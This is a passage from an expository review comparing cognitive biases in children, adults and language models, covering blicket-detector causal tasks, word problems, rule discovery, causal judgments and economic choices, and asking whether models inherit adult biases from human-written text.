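Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, compared children and adults on a task where trying a block could bring a reward or a penalty. The good and bad blocks differed by a combination of two features, such as color and pattern. After a bad result, adults avoided similar blocks and so never saw the evidence that their first, simpler rule was wrong. Children aged 4 to 7 also expected similar blocks to bring a penalty, but they were more willing to try them, and they learned the true rule better. When the researchers gave each group the kind of evidence the other had collected, adults learned like children and children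 learned like adults.

This can't explain the blicket results, because the children and adults saw the same events and still reached different conclusions. Psychologists also disagree about whether younger children explore more broadly in general. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* describes a growing debate, with some findings showing that older children explore more widely and younger ones repeat themselves.

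### Accumulated experience or a less exploratory mind

Researchers in this field offer two explanations for the age difference, which they regard as compatible. The first is that adults have seen many more causes at work than children have, and may have learned to expect OR rules. The worked example illustrates this explanation.

The second is that the mind itself becomes less exploratory with age. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, compares growing up to simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for solutions to a problem. The search starts at a high "temperature", jumping between very different answers, and gradually cools until it makes only small improvements to its current answer. A cool search is quick, but it can get stuck on an answer that is better than similar ones when a very different answer would be better still. Gopnik links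 the cooling to changes in the brain, including the pruning of connections between neurons and the frontal areas' increasing control over other areas.

Temperature can explain the results only if it affects how learners search. If it only flattened a learner's final probabilities, as a high temperature does when a language model picks a token, it would bring them closer to even without changing which was larger. At a temperature of 2, the adult in the example would raise the probability of AND from 0.34 to 0.42 and still favor OR. A high temperature could produce the children's answers only if the evidence already favors AND and adults miss this because they stop searching at OR. Lucas and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish this account from one in which children have less settled priors.

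The social experiment by Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues is the best evidence that experience alone doesn't explain how children and adults differ. Participants watched two dolls play on one toy and avoid another, and then explained why. Both dolls behaved alike, which suggested that the cause was the toys ("the trampoline is dangerous") rather than the dolls' personalities. Adults tend to explain behavior by personality even when the evidence points to the situation. In a baseline condition without clear evidence, adolescents aged 12 to 14 also favored personality, much more than 4-year-olds did. But when the evidence pointed to the toys, the adolescents accepted that explanation more readily than either 6-year-olds or adults, even though they had already learned to expect personality to be the cause.

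But the same adolescents had answered almost exactly like adults on the blicket machine. A general loss of flexibility would have shown up in both tasks. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescents are especially open to new ideas about other people, perhaps because of puberty or the new social life that comes with it. If they are right, neither the amount of experience nor a single change in the mind can explain both sets of results. The personality bias also appears to be weaker in several East Asian populations than among Americans and Europeans, which suggests that what people learn from those around them affects the bias.

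Wente and colleagues provide a weaker test of the idea that weaker frontal control makes for a more open mind. They asked their American preschoolers to say "day" to a picture of the moon and "night" to a picture of the sun, which measures how well a child can hold back an automatic response. If the idea were right, the children who did badly on this task might have been better at inferring AND, but the researchers found no significant correlation. All of these children were 4 or 5, though, so they may have been too alike for a link to show.

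Only experience has a clear counterpart in training on text. Repair guides, accident reports and medical advice record what adults have learned about causes, and a model trained on such text can acquire a low prior for AND rules without ever handling a machine.

People's text mostly records the explanations they settled on, not how they searched for them. If adults often settle on OR because they explore less and stop looking too soon, a model trained on their conclusions would learn that people usually settle on OR, which is again a prior. Learning this would not give the model the habit of stopping early.

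Model training has its own cooling process, since developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as pretraining goes on. But the schedule would be the same if preschoolers had written the entire corpus, so a bias caused by the schedule would not be inherited from adults. The comparison with childhood is also loose. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* points out that simulated annealing makes no prediction about what kind of learning is taking place or whether it changes when infancy ends.

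The experience explanation therefore fits the inheritance hypothesis best. But it fits the shared-world explanation equally well, since Lucas and colleagues think it plausible that OR systems are more common than AND systems in everyday life.

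## Language models on the same causal task

If models inherit the disjunctive bias from text written by adults, they should solve the blicket task like adults rather than preschoolers. Researchers began giving language models versions of the task in 2022. The early models gave mostly confused answers, and the evidence for an adult-like bias comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

### Early tests of GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA

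Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, described two machines to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM: a striped one that followed an AND rule and a dotted one that followed an OR rule. The researchers then listed results from a new machine and asked which objects were blickets and which of the two machines the new one resembled. GPT-3 got the rule right but often named too many objects. PaLM made one mistake about the rule, on an OR machine. There were too few answers to establish a preference, but they showed no sign of a disjunctive bias.

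Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, ran classic experiments from developmental psychology on Google's LaMDA and scored its answers from 0 to 5. On the AND/OR blicket task, its average scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.12, too low to show which rule it favored. It did better on a task about gears, scoring 3.42 when one gear pushed another and 2.02 when the machine worked only if both gears pushed each other. The researchers suggest that LaMDA relied on the causal relationships most common in text.

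### A text game with a measurable best strategy

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the blicket task into a text game. The model reads that it is in a room with a machine and several objects, some of which are blickets. With each command, it moves one object onto or off the machine, and the game shows whether the machine's light is on. The model can take up to 32 steps or stop earlier. The researchers then show it the full record and ask whether each object is a blicket. The model passes only if every answer is right.

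Every game has two blickets, among four objects in the easier version and eight in the harder one. The instructions don't include the number of blickets or the two possible rules, so a model has to generate the AND rule without a hint.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner from DeepSeek, and smaller open models from Google and Alibaba. The deepseek-chat model answers directly, while deepseek-reasoner reasons at length before answering. Each model played at least 16 games for every combination of task description and prompting style.

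For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that always makes the move with the highest expected information gain. Information gain measures how much a test reduces uncertainty. If all the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, it is:

information gain = log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after the test)

A test that rules out half the hypotheses provides 1 bit of information. With N objects there are 2^N possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 32 hypotheses for four objects and 512 for eight. A player can't know the result of a test in advance, so the program averages the information gained over the possible results.

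In a simplified case, a player knows that exactly two of four objects are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, so the player starts with 12 hypotheses.

| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses left if the light is on | Hypotheses left if the light is off | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 9 | 0.81 bits |
| Two | 6 | 6 | 1 bit |
| Three | 9 | 3 | 0.81 bits |

The best first test uses two objects. Testing one or three yields 2 bits of information one time in four, but only 0.4 bits otherwise.

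The program identified the blickets in every game under both rules. With eight objects, it needed an average of 12.7 steps for AND machines and 14.6 for OR machines. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that AND machines are not inherently harder, so a model that does worse on them must have a bias toward OR.

### How the models played

The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and systematically worse on AND machines than on OR machines. This gap appeared across model families, sizes and prompting styles.

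The models also often explored poorly. The researchers scored each player by the share of hypotheses its tests had ruled out. The table converts these scores into the average number of hypotheses, out of 512, left at the end of an eight-object game.

| Player | OR machine | AND machine |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gain program | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| deepseek-chat | 13 | 34 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 23 | 65 |
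| Random moves | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97 | 104 |

On AND machines, deepseek-reasoner's tests were no more informative than random moves, and GPT-4o mini's were much less informative under both rules. But random moves also left about twice as many hypotheses unresolved on AND machines as on OR machines. A random player has no bias, so some of the models' gap must come from the game. GX-Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and perfect play as 1. GPT-4o's gap was still wide on this scale (0.98 for OR and 0.38 for AND), while deepseek-chat's was small (0.58 and 0.47). The scores varied so much between games that even GPT-4o's gap is only a rough estimate.

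On AND machines, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini explored less efficiently when set to reason at greater length. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify the models' existing preference for OR, or that the models may be too specialized in the checkable problems they were trained on.

### Answers from complete evidence

A model can fail the game because it runs uninformative tests or because it draws the wrong conclusion from good ones. To separate these causes, the researchers gave every model the same records of eight-object games, including games in which the information-gain program's tests left only one possible answer.

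On AND machines, all the models answered more accurately from the program's records than from GPT-4o's, so poor exploration was part of the problem. Only deepseek-reasoner came close to perfect accuracy, though. Even with the program's records, GPT-4o was less accurate on AND machines, which shows that its bias affects how it interprets evidence as well as how it gathers it.

Two of the models' written explanations illustrate these errors. In one game, the light came on only when objects 2 and 5 were on the machine together. GPT-4o wrongly wrote that object 2 had turned on the light alone, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. In another game, deepseek-reasoner added seven objects to the machine one at a time, and the light came on with the last. It concluded that the last object was the only blicket, overlooking that one of the other six might also be necessary. In both cases, the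 model treated one object as sufficient to turn on the light. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### The comparisons with children and adults

In their first comparison with humans, GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the experiment by Lucas and colleagues. The models read training records that supported the AND rule, the OR rule or neither, followed by the ambiguous evidence about new objects. They were then asked whether the object that had failed three times on its own was a blicket. Like the adults in the original experiment, and unlike most of the 4-year-olds, the models generally favored OR even after AND training.

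This is better evidence of a skewed prior than the game, because the models did not choose any tests and the new evidence fit both rules. A model that answers "no" after AND training either did not use the training or gave it too little weight.

In the second comparison, the researchers had models play with three objects and compared their exploration with that of the preschoolers on the virtual machine. The preschoolers had explored about as much under one rule as under the other, but the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner on OR machines. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that bias shaped the models' exploration.

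A simpler explanation is that the models stopped once they had reached an answer. They were told to identify the blickets and that they could leave early. The children kept playing long after they had found a way to light the machine, so the number of tests they ran is a poor measure of when they thought they knew the rule. The measures also differ, since a model's step moves one object and a child's check tests a whole arrangement. The comparison included no adults, so it could show that models differ from children but not that they resemble adults.

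### Removing the bias

GX-Chen and colleagues also found a way to reduce the bias without retraining the model. They reasoned that if a model's prior is skewed toward OR, it should help to make the model consider many hypotheses on equal terms. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a set of different hypotheses as short computer programs. Each one names some blickets and a rule.
2. Ordinary software runs each program on the results so far and discards any that got one wrong.
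3. The model picks a move meant to disprove hypotheses that remain. If none remain, it writes new ones.
4. At the end, the model answers the questions with the surviving and discarded hypotheses in front of it.

The method discards duplicate hypotheses and weights the rest equally, so a hypothesis that the model would have generated a hundred times counts no more than one it would have generated once. The set's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is then the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Each additional hypothesis therefore makes the starting beliefs more uncertain.

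With enough hypotheses, models explored better and answered AND questions as accurately as OR questions in the eight-object game. GPT-4o's exploration also differed less between the two rules.

But the method changes more than the prior. Its instructions tell the model to consider only rules in which one blicket or all of them must be on the machine, which nearly tells it that the options are OR and AND. Software also checks hypotheses against the record instead of the model, a task on which GPT-4o had made errors. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

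The success shows that these models can use an AND hypothesis once one is listed, but not why they rarely generated one before. A model could have acquired a preference for OR from adults' mistakes, from accurate descriptions of ordinary machines or from later training, and listing alternatives would help in every case.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) also tried to improve models' performance, in *Failing to Falsify*. They used a version of the game with a third rule, under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. Without help, the models they tested eventually found the right answer in 11% to 80% of games. When the researchers told Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, to test the opposite of some feature of its current hypothesis, its success rate rose from 57% to 86%. They also fine-tuned the model on responses it had written under a similar instruction in a different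 task, about rules for number sequences. This raised its success rate with blickets to 77%. The same training had no clear effect on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Jhaveri and colleagues do not report results for each rule, so the gains may not reflect a weaker preference for OR. But the gains show that developers can change how a model tests hypotheses without changing what it read in pretraining.

### Adults who choose their own tests

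Samiei and colleagues let adults run their own tests on a website and gave six language models the same problem. They called the blickets "nexioms" so that participants who had heard of blicket experiments would not recognize the task.

The 306 participants were 22 to 35 years old. Each saw a machine with four objects, two of which were nexioms. The researchers divided them into three equal groups:

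- Active participants tested any combination they liked and stopped when they were ready.
- Passive participants watched the tests of one active participant.
- Proposers suggested tests of their own but saw the results of an active participant's tests instead.

Half of each group had an AND machine and half had an OR machine. Everyone then chose the nexioms. The researchers described the two possible rules only after this, and then asked which one applied.

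Among active participants, 34 of 51 found both the nexioms and the rule on the AND machine, compared with 48 of 51 on the OR machine. Most adults can therefore learn an AND rule, but they find it harder than an OR rule. Of those with an AND machine, 16% recognized the rule but chose the wrong objects, and another 16% got both wrong.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that adults failed in earlier studies largely because they had to watch tests instead of choosing the tests themselves. The results from their passive group only partly support this. On the AND machine, 69% of active participants identified the nexioms, compared with 45% of passive participants who had seen the same tests. More active participants also identified the rule (82% versus 69%), but with groups of 51, that difference could be due to chance.

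The passive participants also did far better than the undergraduates tested by Lucas and colleagues. Only a quarter of those undergraduates gave the answer that implied AND. Neither group chose its own tests, so that can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the undergraduates had to interpret new evidence that fit both rules, while the passive participants saw the results of their active partners, who could keep testing until only one rule was left. Another is that the question about the rule offered AND as one of two answers, so someone who had never thought of AND could recognize it there.

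The proposers did worst. On the AND machine, only 12% identified the nexioms, while guessing a pair would succeed one time in six. They saw the same results as the passive group, so planning tests without seeing their outcomes seems to have distracted them.

These findings count against the idea that adults have a fixed inability to reason about joint causes. They are compatible with adults having a prior that favors OR, which strong enough evidence can override. The study included no children and did not repeat the test with ambiguous evidence, so it can't show whether active exploration would close the gap between adults and preschoolers.

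It does fill a gap in the earlier comparison of exploration. Active adults ran an average of 9.6 tests on AND machines and 6.4 on OR machines. The models that GX-Chen and colleagues tested also explored more on AND machines, so they resembled adults in this respect too.

### Results from newer models

Samiei and colleagues ran each of the six models 24 times per rule. The table shows how often a player found both the objects and the rule.

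| Player | AND machine | OR machine |
|---|---|---|
| Active adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

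GPT-5 did better than the average adult on AND machines, and the small difference between its two scores could be due to chance. The other five models had a clear gap between theirs. Samiei and colleagues also compared the models with "top" human participants, whom they chose for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them. They report that even strong models generally scored below this group on AND machines. The 24 runs provide less information than 24 different problems would, because they are six problems repeated four times at a temperature of 0, where a model's answers vary little.

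The model deepseek-reasoner never failed on an OR machine but solved only a third of the AND machines. Yet it had answered almost perfectly under both rules when GX-Chen and colleagues gave it complete evidence. If the two studies used similar versions of the model, its main weakness is in choosing tests or deciding when to stop testing. GPT-4o also misjudged evidence that someone else had gathered, so the two models may have the same gap for different reasons.

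The newest model with published results on the task appears to be Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every standard game under both rules. The instructions described both rules at the start, so the model didn't have to generate the AND rule itself.

They then made the task harder by changing the rule mid-game without telling the model. At first, the light came on only when objects A and B were on the machine together. After it had come on three times, the machine needed C, D and E instead. The model gathered evidence after the change in 30 games, and found the new answer in 22 of them. In the other eight, it named all five objects. A model with a disjunctive bias would be expected to name too few causes, so these errors look more like a failure to narrow down the possibilities.

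GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also trained on human text but did not clearly show a disjunctive bias, which suggests that bias in adults' text is not enough to produce one in finished models. They may still have a prior that favors OR but gather or weigh evidence well enough to overcome it. The test with ambiguous evidence could reveal such a prior, but neither study included it.

### Whether AND rules need more tests

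The two main studies disagree about whether AND machines are inherently harder than OR machines. GX-Chen and colleagues say they are not, because the information-gain program needed about as many steps for both rules. Samiei and colleagues say AND rules take more evidence, and found that even successful people and models ran more tests on AND machines. They argue that one object turning on the light settles a lot on an OR machine, while two objects turning it on together on an AND machine leave open whether either would have been enough alone.

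The disagreement disappears once we account for the starting point. An OR machine lights up when at least one blicket is on it, and an AND machine stays dark when at least one blicket is missing from it. Every test of an OR machine therefore has an equally informative counterpart on an AND machine, in which the objects on the machine are swapped with those off it and darkness is treated as light.

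In the simplified case with four objects, if one object alone turns on the light, the rule must be OR and that object is a blicket. If three objects together leave the light off, the rule must be AND and the missing object is a blicket. Either result leaves three of the 12 hypotheses.

So neither rule needs more tests in principle, but the usual way of exploring favors OR. Players who add objects one at a time to an empty machine tend to solve OR machines faster, while those who start with every object on the machine and remove them tend to solve AND machines faster. The adults typically began with one object and moved on to two. In the text game, each object had a 90% chance of starting on the floor, and filling the machine took one step per object. This probably explains why even random moves were less informative on AND machines.

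A lower score on AND machines is therefore weak evidence of a biased prior. It may only mean that the player started with small tests and stopped too early. The results are stronger when the models were given complete or ambiguous evidence, because they didn't choose the tests.

### From "adult-like" to "inherited from adults"

GX-Chen and colleagues showed that models resembled adults more than they resembled 4-year-olds. Alderete and colleagues write that the study "showed" that models inherit the bias from training data, but several things weaken the inference from resemblance to inheritance.

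The comparison rests on little human data. GX-Chen and colleagues tested no people, and their human figures for inference come from a single experiment by Lucas and colleagues, in which only 28 adults had AND training.

With only two age groups, a model can easily look adult without having copied anything from adults. For example, a model that ignored the training and always answered "no" would be much closer to the adults than to the children, because most adults also answered "no" after AND training. The 12- to 14-year-olds in Gopnik and colleagues' study answered much as the adults did, so "adult-like" models are also adolescent-like. A closer match across several ages, kinds of training and objects would be less likely to happen by chance.

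Children and adults also watched real objects and had to remember what happened, while the models read a complete written record. A model may have trouble tracking which objects are on the machine after a long series of commands, and this would cause the most errors when the answer depends on a combination of objects. No children or adults read the same records, so the studies can't separate the effect of the format from that of the rule.

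Another problem is that models may already know the task. In pilot work with LaMDA, Kosoy and colleagues found that it cited blicket papers in its answers, so they changed the word to "zerpda". GX-Chen and colleagues kept "blicket" in their instructions. Developers can also train models on such puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked training problems, includes one about predicting whether a set of objects will turn on a blicket detector. In its printed example, one object is enough to turn on the light. Practice on similar puzzles could teach a model to expect OR without the model learning this from adults' biased reasoning. But published studies also describe AND machines, so familiarity could just as well help a model think of them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

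Even a close match between models and adults would not rule out the shared-world explanation. Text written by adults can't alone explain why GPT-5 solved 22 AND machines and deepseek-chat solved one. Both models learned from large amounts of such text, so the difference must come from something else, such as model size, data selection or later training.

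## Other biases compared between people and models

The disjunctive bias is one error on one family of tasks, so a model could share it with adults by coincidence. A model that had learned from text how often people make each kind of error should share many of their errors, and in the same direction. The biases strongest in people should be among its strongest, and within a task it should make more errors on the questions people find hard.

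Matches between a model and people on many biases would be hard to explain by chance. If the model's errors had a 50% chance of going in the same direction as people's, it would match them on one bias half the time, but on all of ten unrelated biases only about once in a thousand. Biases on which the model and people differ matter just as much, and a study of a single bias can't show how many there are.

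If models inherit biases from human-written text, the easiest mismatch to explain is a bias that differs only in size between people and models. A model that picks its most likely answer can turn a majority tendency into a near-certainty. Models do exaggerate some moral biases, which a later section covers. A bias that is missing or reversed in models is harder to reconcile with inheritance, unless the bias was never present in people's writing.

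### Children's difficulties with word problems

Children write very little of the text that models learn from, so their characteristic errors make a useful comparison. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, tested models for three difficulties that psychologists have documented in children:

- Misleading wording. If Alice has 5 apples, children work out Bob's number more easily from "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" than from "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob". In the second version "more" suggests addition, but the answer needs subtraction.
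- Comparisons. Children do better when Alice gives away 3 of her 5 apples (a transfer) than when Bob has 3 fewer than she does, although both problems come down to 5 − 3.
- Carrying. Taking 3 from 22 means borrowing from the tens column, which puts a load on working memory.

The researchers generated new problems in pairs that differed only in the feature being tested, and gave each model 500 pairs for each difficulty. They tested Meta's Llama 2, two models from Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the models answered correctly when they reasoned step by step.

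| Model | Consistent / misleading wording | Transfer / comparison | No carry / carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 67 / 29 | 79 / 48 | 74 / 79 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 83 / 61 | 99 / 76 | 97 / 96 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62 / 34 | 83 / 52 | 79 / 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89 / 88 | 97 / 93 | 98 / 98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90 / 72 | 99 / 91 | 100 / 100 |

Across all models and ways of prompting, misleading wording significantly lowered accuracy in 20 of 23 tests, and comparisons did so in all but two. Carrying made a significant difference in only one test. Some models had little room to show a carry effect because they solved over 95% of the problems either way. But Mistral's smaller model made many errors and was about as accurate with a carry as without.

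This split fits a selective version of the inheritance hypothesis. Psychologists partly attribute the carry effect to people's limited working memory, and someone who writes down a sum records the answer but not how hard it was to work out. Habits of wording do appear in text, so models may pick up only the difficulties that show in what people write.

A human bias can leave a trace in text without causing errors. Opedal and colleagues searched three public collections of word problems and found 15 comparisons with consistent wording and 3 with misleading wording. They estimated that the collections also contained 260 transfer problems. A model trained on such collections is trained on far more of the kinds of problem that children find easy, even if every printed solution is correct. The researchers suggest that people who write word problems may favor consistent wording because of their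 own bias. Teachers might also choose it deliberately to avoid confusing their pupils. The researchers couldn't check the models' training data, and 18 comparisons are a very small sample.

A related tendency appeared by accident when GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to correct the grammar of the generated problems without changing anything else. It sometimes rewrote misleading comparisons as consistent ones, which suggests that the model had learned to predict the consistent form.

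The study tested no children, and the researchers compared models with children only on whether each effect was present. The study also doesn't show that models are more like children than adults, since adults also do worse with misleading wording. Opedal and colleagues point out that a bias found in children but not in adults would be more revealing. If models had such a bias, text written by adults would be an unlikely source.

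*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from the perspective of mathematics education, argues that models have become excellent at word problems but, like many students, seem to solve them without making sense of the situation described. Students and models could each learn this shortcut independently, because it works on most school problems.

### Logic and rule discovery

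People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Many accept that if all flowers need water and roses need water, then roses are flowers, although this does not follow. Psychologists call such influences content effects. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) reported that the language models they tested, like people, reasoned better when the correct answer agreed with everyday knowledge.

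A model could show content effects without having read any bad arguments. Training rewards it for giving high probability to sentences people are likely to write, and "roses are flowers" is likely whatever premises come before it.

Eisape and colleagues' comparison of syllogisms, described earlier, was a stricter test because it compared errors item by item, and the errors matched only partly. The order of the premises also affected the models as it affects people, but this is weak evidence for inheritance, since the architecture alone might produce an order effect.

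More recently, Jhaveri and colleagues mainly studied confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They adapted a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. Participants proposed other triples, heard whether each one fit, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tests 8-10-12 hears that it fits but learns little. Testing 1-2-3 would refute the guess, because it fits the hidden rule but not the guessed one.

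Wason's measure divides the number of tests that contradict the participant's current guess by the number that fit it, so a low ratio means a strong bias. The ratio was 1.79 for the six people whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for everyone else.

Jhaveri and colleagues had 11 models play 80 games each, with up to 45 tests per game to find a hidden rule such as "all odd". Every model favored tests that fit its guess, and the ratio of tests that didn't fit to tests that did ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The models were thus biased in the same direction as people, and some were more one-sided than the people who got the rule wrong at first. Higher ratios went with more success in both models and people.

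Three of the models could play with or without written reasoning, which gave an unexpected result:

| Model | Rules found without reasoning | Rules found with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Reasoning helped the models find more rules but also made their choice of tests more one-sided, so a model can become more capable while its bias becomes more human-like.

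It is less clear whether this habit is an error or came from people. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing what you expect to work is often sensible. If the true rule is narrower than your guess, a test that fits the guess can refute it. The strategy does badly in Wason's experiment because the rule is so broad, and Jhaveri and colleagues also used mostly broad rules. A model may also have a simpler reason to test matching triples. It has just written down its guess, and in text, examples commonly follow the statement of a rule.

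The comparison of sizes is also rough, because the human ratios come from only 29 people and one rule. In addition, the models had to state a guess before every test, while people could announce theirs whenever they liked.

Remedies that psychologists designed for people also helped the models. One is an instruction to test the opposite of a feature, which also helped with blickets. Another is an instruction to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. With these instructions, the reasoning models' average success rose from 42% to 56%. Models without reasoning benefited much less, and some did worse when told to find two rules. A remedy that works on both people and models shows that both test too few alternatives, but not that they do so for the same reason.

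### Judgments about causes

Causal judgment is the clearest example of a task where people make errors that most models don't. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 undergraduates from an earlier experiment. Each problem described two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society. The students and models rated how likely one event was, given information about the others.

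The burglar alarm from an earlier section, which either an intruder or the wind can set off, illustrates two errors people tend to make. If it rings and you learn that the wind was blowing, an intruder becomes less likely, because the wind already explains the noise. This is called explaining away, and people do too little of it. If you don't know whether the alarm rang, learning that the wind was blowing shouldn't change how likely you think an intruder is. People often let one cause affect their belief in the other anyway, which is called a Markov violation.

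Dettki and colleagues measured explaining away as a difference between two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2 absent) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2 present)

The difference was about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most models. Most models also had Markov violations close to zero, unlike the students. Only a minority of models linked the two causes as people do.

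Yet the models' ratings correlated with the students' ratings, with rank correlations of up to about 0.85. People and models agreed, for example, that the effect was more likely when more of its causes were present. Such agreement can raise a correlation without any shared bias, so a high correlation between people and models across many questions is poor evidence that models inherit their biases from human-written text.

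Weak explaining away may not even be an error here, because the stories don't say how strong the causes are or whether anything else could produce the effect. The researchers described each participant's ratings with a formula. If both causes are equally strong, it reads:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

Here n is the number of stated causes present, m is the strength of each, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Two hypothetical reasoners show why these assumptions matter. Both start by giving each cause a 50% chance of being present and apply Bayes' rule perfectly after learning that the effect occurred.

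| What the reasoner assumes | Probability of cause 1 if cause 2 is absent | Probability of cause 1 if cause 2 is present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong causes, little else at work (m = 0.8, b = 0.1) | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Weaker causes, much else at work (m = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The second reasoner explains away very little but has made no mistake. Dettki and colleagues fitted their formula to the ratings and found that the students gave more weight to unmentioned factors than most models did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed the effect almost entirely to the stated causes. Part of the gap between people and models may therefore come from how they read the problem. Different values of m and b can't explain the Markov violations, because the formula keeps the two causes independent whatever those values are.

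Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment seems to be evidence for the opposite view, because people and models both rated a cause as stronger when it was in the middle of a chain. But the match is less close across all the conditions. People rated the middle cause about 9 points higher than a cause with two separate effects, and about 7 points higher than a cause with a single effect and nothing before it. They did not rate the last two differently. The models' average ratings were 67.6 for the middle cause, 64.9 for the cause with two effects and 55.1 for the cause with a single effect, so they rated the last two almost 10 points apart. They rated the middle cause only about 3 points higher than the cause with two effects, which is the main comparison that Keshmirian and colleagues make.

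The human effect is also uncertain. Both differences were statistically significant, but the paper also reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. These were slightly below 1, meaning the data fit no difference slightly better.

Keshmirian and colleagues expected models to acquire biases that show in how people use language, but not those that people learn only through experience. This could explain why some biases appear in models and others don't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested a bias of the second kind, the illusion of causality, which usually develops through direct experience. For example, people who see a patient take a pill and recover often conclude that the pill works, even if just as many patients recover without it.

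The researchers wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which the treatment made no difference. For instance, 40% might recover with a pill and 40% without it. Three models then rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale where 0 meant it did not work.

| Model | Median rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 20.5% |

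The ratings were no lower for invented diseases and medicines, so the models weren't simply recalling that a treatment works. These results appear to contradict the prediction, because the models showed a bias that people mainly learn through experience.

But the study can't establish that the models have the human bias. Carro and colleagues tested no people and consider the existing human data too different for a fair comparison. They also note that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would be a problem because any rating above 0 counted as an illusion. None of the lists described a treatment that worked, so the results can't distinguish a model that overrates useless treatments from one that gives every treatment a middling score because it can't keep track of 100 patients.

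### Choices about money

Economists have compared people and models on a wider range of biases. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions from well-known experiments, 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, such as how much risk to accept, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how likely an event was. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that people gave most often in earlier research) or other.

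The table shows how often the four largest recent models in the study gave the human-like answer to the preference questions.

| What people tend to do | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Weigh losses more than equal gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Give too much weight to small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
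| Judge a decision in isolation from others | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefer known odds to unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Be more impatient about rewards available now | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

If shared human text were the main cause, the columns should look more alike. All four models preferred known odds, but none gave the human answer about small probabilities. Psychologists and economists have written about both tendencies for decades. Most of the figures are 0% or 100%, so we can't tell much from the table about whether the models' biases are as large as people's.

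On the belief questions, the same models were mostly rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mainly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each did so on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. None of the four ever committed the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of luck to reverse itself) or the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). Many texts that describe these well-known errors also give the right answer, so the models may have learned it from them.

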